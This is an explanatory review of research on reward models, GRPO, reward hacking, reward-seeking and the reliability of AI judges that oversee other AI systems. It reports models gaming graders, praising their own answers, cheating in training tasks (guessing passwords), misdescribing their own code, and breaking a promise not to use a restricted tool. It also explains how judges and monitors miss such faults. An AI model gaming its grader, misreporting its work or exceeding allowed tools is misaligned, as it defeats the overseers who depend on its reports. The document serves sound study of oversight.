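The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model or judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the scores affects which response is kept. If several responses tie for first place, the choice between them is arbitrary.

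Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original chatbot. The penalty uses the KL divergence, K. To compute K, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new chatbot is than the original to write a response, and average this over the new chatbot's responses. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the probabilities that perfect optimisation would reach for a reward r:

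new probability = original probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies Z and each response's weight by the same factor. The gaps between rewards have a large effect. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies a response's odds relative to another by 7.4, and a three-point lead multiplies them by 403. If longer training has widened a reward model's margins, the chatbot therefore shifts further toward high-scoring responses, even if the reward model is no better at judging quality.

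A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the chatbot write a group of responses to each prompt and converts their rewards to advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If a judge gives all eight responses in a group a score of 8, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

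If one of the eight responses gets a 9 by chance, the average is 8.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. That response has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65, and each of the others has −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38. An advantage of 2.65 is the largest possible in a group of eight (√7). A 10 or an 8.01 would have produced the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

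Such accidents can be frequent. Suppose a judge gives equally good responses an 8 90% of the time and a 9 otherwise. In groups of eight responses, all the scores agree only 43% of the time, and the other 57% of groups produce updates from noise alone. Over many groups, these updates largely cancel if every kind of response gets a 9 equally often. But if responses that end with a summary, for example, get a 9 slightly more often, training favours summaries, even though most individual updates are noise.

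Ties waste computation too. *Search-RSI* (2026) trained search agents and found that, with a fixed set of tasks, the average reward approached 0.7 and the outcomes within most groups were identical. Its method kept supplying tasks that the agent solved about half the time. That works when ties arise because tasks are too easy or too hard, but a judge that gives nearly everything an 8 will also produce ties on tasks of suitable difficulty.

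A finer score can preserve the training signal for longer. *Think Before You Score* (2026) trained image models with a reward model that reasons before it scores, and the scores within groups still varied late in training. Models need this variation to learn, but it could come from differences in quality or from scoring errors.

### How the score and quality come apart

Suppose that each score is the sum of a response's quality and an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of eight responses then scores about 2.0 points above average, with 1.0 from quality and 1.0 from error. The highest-scoring of 100 scores about 3.5 points above average, and half of that is again quality. Quality therefore keeps rising with the score, but only half as much.

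Quality falls only if errors are especially large among the responses with the highest scores, which training can cause. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that a reward model learns from a finite sample of text, while the chatbot's responses move further from that sample as training continues. The reward model must then extrapolate. In an extreme example, Christian, Kirk and colleagues searched directly for high rewards and found ungrammatical strings.

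Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this over-optimisation in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models (proxies) on its preferences, and then optimised against the proxies. The gold reward rose in proportion to √K at first and later declined, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

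### How far the data support optimisation

Aouad and colleagues supply that law. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average true reward can rise by at most

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The formula combines two limits, one of which comes from the amount of optimisation. Moving the original chatbot's choices by K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). For best-of-n sampling, the usual value is K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8 and 8.0 for n = 8,192.

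The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so they can at most identify the best of this small set. The best of m draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 ln m) above average, which gives the second part of the formula. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets that come close to the limit, with √M in place of M inside the logarithm, and prove that the same growth holds when the labels are noisy.

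Multiplying the number of comparisons by ten raises ln M by 2.3, and multiplying n by ten raises K by about the same amount. Under this law, a developer who collects ten times the data can therefore justify sampling at most about ten times as many responses. Sampling more brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

The model predicts that the gain will stop growing, but doesn't by itself predict a decline. An ideal proxy in the model gives each response its expected reward, given the data. Responses that the data don't cover get the average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring response therefore never does harm, and the predicted gain equals the true gain on average. A decline requires a proxy that gives high scores to responses that the data don't cover well.

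To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data contained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, an unchanged chatbot wrote 8,192 responses. For many values of n, the researchers selected the response that the proxy scored highest out of n. They then recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

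For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, a curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. When noise changed 33.6% of the gold model's labels, the √(ln M) curve still explained 95.1%. A curve in ln M did about equally well in both cases (99.0% and 95.4%). These results therefore show that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but they don't establish the square root. With exact labels, the √(ln M) curve was a better fit than the ln M curve for the two larger proxies.

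Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but they simulated it by giving more weight to high-scoring responses among the same 8,192. Real training could reach responses that the original chatbot would almost never write, which is the part of training that Pan and colleagues worry about. The gold standard is also a reward model, so if it and a proxy both give higher scores for the same surface feature, that feature counts as quality in the experiment. The number of comparisons per prompt stayed at 300, so the larger datasets also had more varied prompts. Either the extra comparisons or the more varied prompts could explain the gains.

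### Which features grow

Features can spread during training even if they have no effect on the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the equation becomes

change in average trait = step size × covariance(trait, advantage)

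If the response that scored 9 in the earlier group has 300 words and the other seven have 200 each, the covariance between length and advantage is 33. A step size of 0.1 then raises the average length by 3.3 words. The increase is the same whether the judge gave the 9 for length, for accuracy or by accident.

The paper illustrates the effect with a small simulated model trained with GRPO. A hidden quality determined the reward, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, but it could not spread if no response had it.

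Growth in length during training is therefore weak evidence that a judge favours length, because better responses may simply be longer. Developers need tests like Fein and colleagues' padded solutions, which change the length while keeping the correct answer. The last result from the simulation also matters for reward hacking, because a judge may have a serious flaw that has no effect for most of a training run, until the chatbot writes responses that exploit it. Once such responses score well, they can spread quickly.

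*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment in which both the judge and the chatbot could change during training. Qwen3.5-2B answered questions, mostly about itself, then rated each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria. GRPO used these ratings as rewards, with a group size of 16. All 60 runs used the same prompts in the same order but ended very differently. Some produced models that claimed to have feelings, and at least one produced answers that said they were complete and deserved full marks.

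The self-praise is clearly reward hacking, since calling an answer excellent doesn't improve it. It resembles the favourable cues that Xu and colleagues added to answers, except that here the model produced the cue without being given it. The judge's scores were also highly compressed before training, with 42 of the 71 replies that named a single number giving a 9. Noise in nearly tied ratings, amplified by normalisation, could help explain why the runs diverged, but the lack of criteria is another explanation. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not vary most of the design choices. Because the same model wrote and rated the answers, the result also can't show what would happen with a separate, fixed judge.

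### What might reduce score hacking

Using expected scores would remove most exact ties and the noise from sampling a rating. But group normalisation gives an expected score of 8.01 among seven scores of 8.00 the same advantage as a 9 among seven 8s, so a difference too small to mean anything can have as much effect as a difference of a full point. A developer could instead subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give the 8.01 an advantage of 0.009 and the 9 an advantage of 0.875. This preserves the size of the gap between scores, which helps only if the gap is informative.

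Bounded rewards limit the influence of a single extreme score. One version replaces a response's reward with the share of the original chatbot's responses it beats. Matrenok and colleagues use this win rate in their theory for a different purpose, to preserve the variety of a model's solutions. A response that already beats 99% of the original chatbot's responses can gain only another 0.01, however high its raw reward goes. With β = 0.5, the formula for perfect optimisation can then multiply the odds of one response against another by at most 7.4. GRPO already has a limit, since advantages in a group of eight responses can't exceed 2.65.

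A win rate preserves the ranking of the responses, so it doesn't help when the judge ranks a bad response first. Pairwise judging may produce fewer ties, but a chatbot trained on its verdicts can still learn whatever the judge wrongly prefers.

Removing a bias can correct the ranking. When Fein and colleagues subtracted the length direction before selecting the best of 64 answers, the older reward model chose correct answers more often, while the newer models' accuracy hardly changed. Such a correction is less reliable in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained keeps producing new responses after the developer has estimated the direction. Those responses may raise the score through another feature, or express length in a way that the direction doesn't capture.

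### Training on a judge's activations

A probe on a judge's activations gives a continuous score that doesn't vary between runs. Girrbach and colleagues recommend these scores and expected scores for best-of-n selection and for combining several teacher models when training another. They argue that training needs finer distinctions than a judge's whole-number ratings provide.

Their experiments tested how well probes score existing responses. Training against a probe is a harder test, because it rewards any text that moves the judge's activations along the probe's direction. That text may be better, or it may just have a feature that correlated with quality in the probe's training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes rarely beat the judge's own verdicts on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is some evidence that this problem could arise.

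In this respect a probe is an ordinary reward model, though it often learns from far fewer labels. The judge's existing knowledge may help the probe learn more from each label, but this depends on the activations keeping their usual meaning for the responses that training produces.

The effect of training also depends on which model's activations the probe reads. If the judge is a separate model with fixed weights, training can raise the score only by changing the chatbot's text. If the probe reads the chatbot's own activations, training could also raise the score by changing how the chatbot represents its text, even if the text stays the same.

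A useful experiment would train separate copies of one chatbot to raise a judge's reported score, its expected score or a probe's score, stopping each copy at several values of K. People who had not rated the probe's training data would then compare the responses. If the probe's score kept rising after the human ratings had levelled off, training would be producing responses that score higher on the probe without being better. A second probe, trained on different labels, might detect this earlier, but not if both probes relied on the same surface feature.

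### Does training make a model aim at its grader?

A model can exploit a flawed score without representing the grader. For example, it may learn to skip difficult software tests because runs that skipped them earned high rewards. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, has beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. It may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader do the same thing whenever the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate them by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that describe its grader as preferring one coding style and its users as preferring the opposite. A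 second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. Then

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the users prefer it

If 70% of the first copy's programs use the style and 20% of the second's do, the gap is 50 percentage points. A single copy would be less informative, because the documents might make the style more familiar or lead the model to think users want it too. Putting the preference in the prompt would also be a poor test, since a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise the test.

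The researchers applied this to several stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so later versions absorbing all the documents more thoroughly can't explain the increase.

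The effect was larger in a test of honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
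| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion didn't make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise in most cases. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the late version's good behaviour may depend on what it thinks earns a reward.

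The measure was also tested on models with known aims. On a set of short Python tasks, models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each showed the largest gap in favour of the authority they were trained to please. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed rewards raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less. Reward hacking can thus strengthen reward-seeking, but the size of the effect differs between models.

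In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training tasks, so the failed replication doesn't refute the o3 result. But it is evidence against treating reward-seeking as an automatic consequence of training on scores.

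The variety of the training tasks may help explain the difference. Working out what the grader wants can help in both coding and writing tasks, whereas skipping software tests earns nothing in a writing task. In a mathematical toy model from *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate even when it starts out very rare. The o3 experiment doesn't test this directly, because it compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks.

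Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to explain why some traits become more common in real training runs. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They argue that to address the root cause of misaligned traits, developers need to identify the pressures that make those traits more common.

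Even a large grader gap doesn't show what motivates the model. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for itself and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The experiments show that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behavior, and that this influence grew during one training run. To tell the motives apart, researchers would need situations where they lead to different choices, such as when pleasing the grader now would make a later modification more likely.

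## How far can AI graders be trusted to oversee other AI systems?

Developers also use AI graders to check how a model behaves, both during training and before release. People can't do this alone because there is too much to read, and they may be unable to tell whether a long proof or program is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a behavioural audit in which an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions per model. Each session could contain dozens of conversations. A judge, Claude Mythos 5, then scored the sessions on several dozen dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy. A person spending half an hour on each session would need about a working year to cover one model.

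Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.8 look for cheating in training episodes. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

### Ranking, passing and flagging

Anthropic notes that its audit scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values are hard to interpret and depend on which scenarios the audit includes. It made such a comparison in July 2026, when it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit. A judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't distort these comparisons, but a judge that is swayed by surface features, such as tone, can. If a new model apologises more readily than the old one, the judge may rate it as more honest for the same conduct, and running more sessions won't remove this error.

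A ranking can also depend on the judge's own ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A judge that is right 80% of the time would give a perfect model a score of only 80%, and it would give a weaker model credit whenever both made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, and underrated more accurate ones. Mythos 5 was also among the models in Anthropic's audit, but it did worse overall than Mythos 5.1, so any favouritism wasn't enough to put it ahead.

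When developers count how many cases pass a threshold, a shift in the judge's scale changes the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an example from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape its choices. The share with a score of 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32 to 36% for three earlier models. If another 10% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts had a score of 5, its share would have been 53% with a judge that scored everything one point higher.

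Such a shift is realistic, since moving to a newer judge in the same model family changed essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) recommends remeasuring a judge's accuracy whenever the model changes. Individual verdicts can also change when the model stays the same. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge reversed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness.

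A judge's small errors matter more when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 0.06% of episodes contain cheating, and a judge flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the honest ones. It would report a cheating rate of 0.15%, and most of its flags would be false alarms. Anthropic's figure of 0.06% therefore implies that its judge had a false alarm rate of at most about 0.06% on those tasks, but it doesn't show how much cheating the judge missed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's rates of correct flags and false alarms in its estimates, and warns of bias when the judge performs unevenly across the evaluation set. If a new model hid its cheating better than earlier ones, its reported rate would be lower even if it cheated just as often.

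Flagging cases for human review depends more on the judge's uncertainty, because people never see a case that the judge wrongly clears with high confidence.

### Why several graders may share a mistake

A common remedy is to use several judges and average their scores. Suppose each of n judges makes an error with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

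(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors leaves 20% of one judge's error variance. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 68% remains, so the typical error shrinks by only 18%. Adding more judges cannot bring the remaining variance below 60%.

The same formula gives an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

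*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on a safety dataset, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models, each with two prompts, had an error correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different providers did not help much, as the correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

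Errors that judges share can make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side in samples of 100 response pairs. For one category, the result was significant in 79% of samples when they treated all ten votes on each pair as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The models judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge clearly beat the panel on two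 of three datasets and tied with it on the third. A panel may still be the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

Wrong labels can inflate these correlations. Three perfect judges tested against a key with 8% wrong answers would each appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 1. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels for the small open models, and the result hardly changed. But those judges were only about 63% accurate, so the finding may not carry over to the three frontier judges. These disagreed with the RewardBench labels on only about 8% of pairs, so a few wrong labels could account for much of the apparent overlap in their errors. This is less of a concern on the safety dataset, where they disagreed with 29% of labels, although safety labels are also more open to dispute.

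Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent, but the weak judges erred much more often. Adding the five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on RewardBench, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

Judges may make the same errors partly because they share biases. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that bias directions extracted from one judge's activations also shift a different judge's score, although each judge encodes the bias in its own coordinates. A response that exploits such a bias could mislead several judges at once, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the response is good.

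### Sending doubtful cases to people

If a developer can identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong, people can review those and leave the rest to the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared two measures of confidence for 50 judges. The first, the verdict margin, is how strongly the judge's output favours the answer it chose. The second is how far the predicted probability from a small probe, which reads one number per layer, is from 50%.

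To compare the measures, they ranked cases by confidence and calculated a score that is in effect the average accuracy over all possible cut-offs. The table gives this score and the accuracy on all cases, in percent. The verdict's accuracy is averaged over both answer orders.

| Benchmark | Verdict, all cases | Verdict, ranked by confidence | Probe, all cases | Probe, ranked by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
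| LLMBar, adversarial | 45.6 | 43.1 | 75.8 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 92.1 |
| MT-Bench | 69.7 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 82.3 |
| JudgeBench | 54.5 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 55.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2 | 62.2 | 56.3 | 59.2 |

On LLMBar, the judges were more confident when they were wrong, so reviewing their least confident verdicts would have caught fewer errors than reviewing verdicts at random. The probe scored 39 points higher, but its higher overall accuracy accounts for 30 of those points. On MT-Bench, ranking by confidence helped the judges' verdicts and the probe about equally. The probe therefore seems mainly to make better decisions where surface features mislead the judge, rather than being generally better at identifying wrong decisions.

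Mukherjee and Sitaram also set a target of at least 90% accuracy for automatic decisions. With that target, the probe could decide all of RewardBench 2 and 88% of the easier RewardBench, but none of the hard, subjective benchmarks. Leaving those cases undecided was right, but it means people must grade all the hardest cases.

The probe also needs labels. The researchers fitted one on 49 judges and applied it to the remaining judge without using any of that judge's labels. The probe beat that judge's own verdict by 7.7 percentage points on LLMBar, but did 0.7 points worse on JudgeBench and 3.1 points worse on RewardBench 2.

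### Graders weaker than the system they grade

Oversight is hardest when the model being graded is more capable than its grader. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that judges seem to assess answers more accurately when they can answer the question themselves, which a weaker grader often can't do.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic can make up for this. In the baseline, a stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic using the same stronger model also assessed the solution and could agree or disagree with it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, all with answers a program could check.

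The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge. The judge's score is macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores poorly.

| Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Task | Gain from critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | +14.0 |
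| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Puzzles | +15.7 |

The first gain depended on the prompt and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In training, accepting a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

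Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of verifying it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. The critic also used the same model as the solver, so it could miss mistakes for the same reason the solver made them.

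Anthropic used older, weaker models to look for ways to cheat in training tasks where a model operates a computer, but Mythos 5.1 later found loopholes they had missed, such as guessing passwords at a login screen. When Anthropic audited the whole set, it found that about half of the environments rewarded such behaviour or left an opening for it. Much more computation, along with better prompts and tools, helped the weaker models find more of the loopholes.

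Judges also miss faults in long pieces of work. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges detect faults in the work of AI research agents. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, detected faults in tool use with 54.5% accuracy and faults in the final report with 47.5% accuracy.

### Labels for cases that people can't judge

Probes and recalibrated judges learn from human labels, which are least reliable when the work is too difficult or too long for people to check. That is also when oversight matters most. Suppose 100 proofs each contain a hidden flaw that an expert would find, but ordinary raters accept 30 of them. A judge perfectly calibrated to those raters would give each proof a 30% chance of being correct, and testing it against the same raters' labels would not reveal the error. Probes and recalibrated judges learn to repeat systematic mistakes like these, while random mistakes do less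 harm because they largely cancel out when there are enough labels.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case in which a person labeling quickly would have marked an automatic grader's correct flags as errors. The grader had flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the solutions and reading the model's explanations, peralice thought the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

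More labels of the same kind don't solve the problem, and even correct labels may be of limited help. Kohli describes a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the need for correctly labelled data by more than half.

One approach is to train a grader on easy cases, where people's labels are good, and hope that it also works on hard ones. There is little evidence that it does. Half of Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges scored at least 89% on the easy part of LLMBar, yet 72% of the judges scored below chance on the adversarial part. More encouragingly, probes that Maiya and colleagues trained on ordinary LLMBar pairs mostly lost less accuracy on the adversarial pairs than a prompted judge did. But people can label the adversarial pairs correctly, so neither result shows how graders do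 on cases that are hard for people. A better test would train a probe on non-experts' labels for easy problems, then check its verdicts on hard problems against known answers.

Another reply is to develop graders on tasks with checkable answers, which removes the dependence on human opinion. The best evidence for this comes from Elasky and colleagues, whose judges improved against an objective standard. They did not test whether the benefit extends to work such as experiment design, where no program can check the answer and a judge may not be able to verify a critic's objection. Automatic checks can also be wrong, as Anthropic's faulty training environments show.

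Unsupervised read-outs are built without human labels. Maiya and colleagues' read-outs usually matched reference answers better than the judges' stated choices did. But Mukherjee and Sitaram found that on the adversarial part of LLMBar, applying the output layer to earlier layers gave the wrong verdict at every depth, and averaging all the layers was only 46.1% accurate. Only a probe trained on labels recovered the right preference. A strong pattern that an unsupervised method finds in the activations may be the judge's preference for polished answers, so checking whether it tracks quality still requires some cases where people know the right answer.
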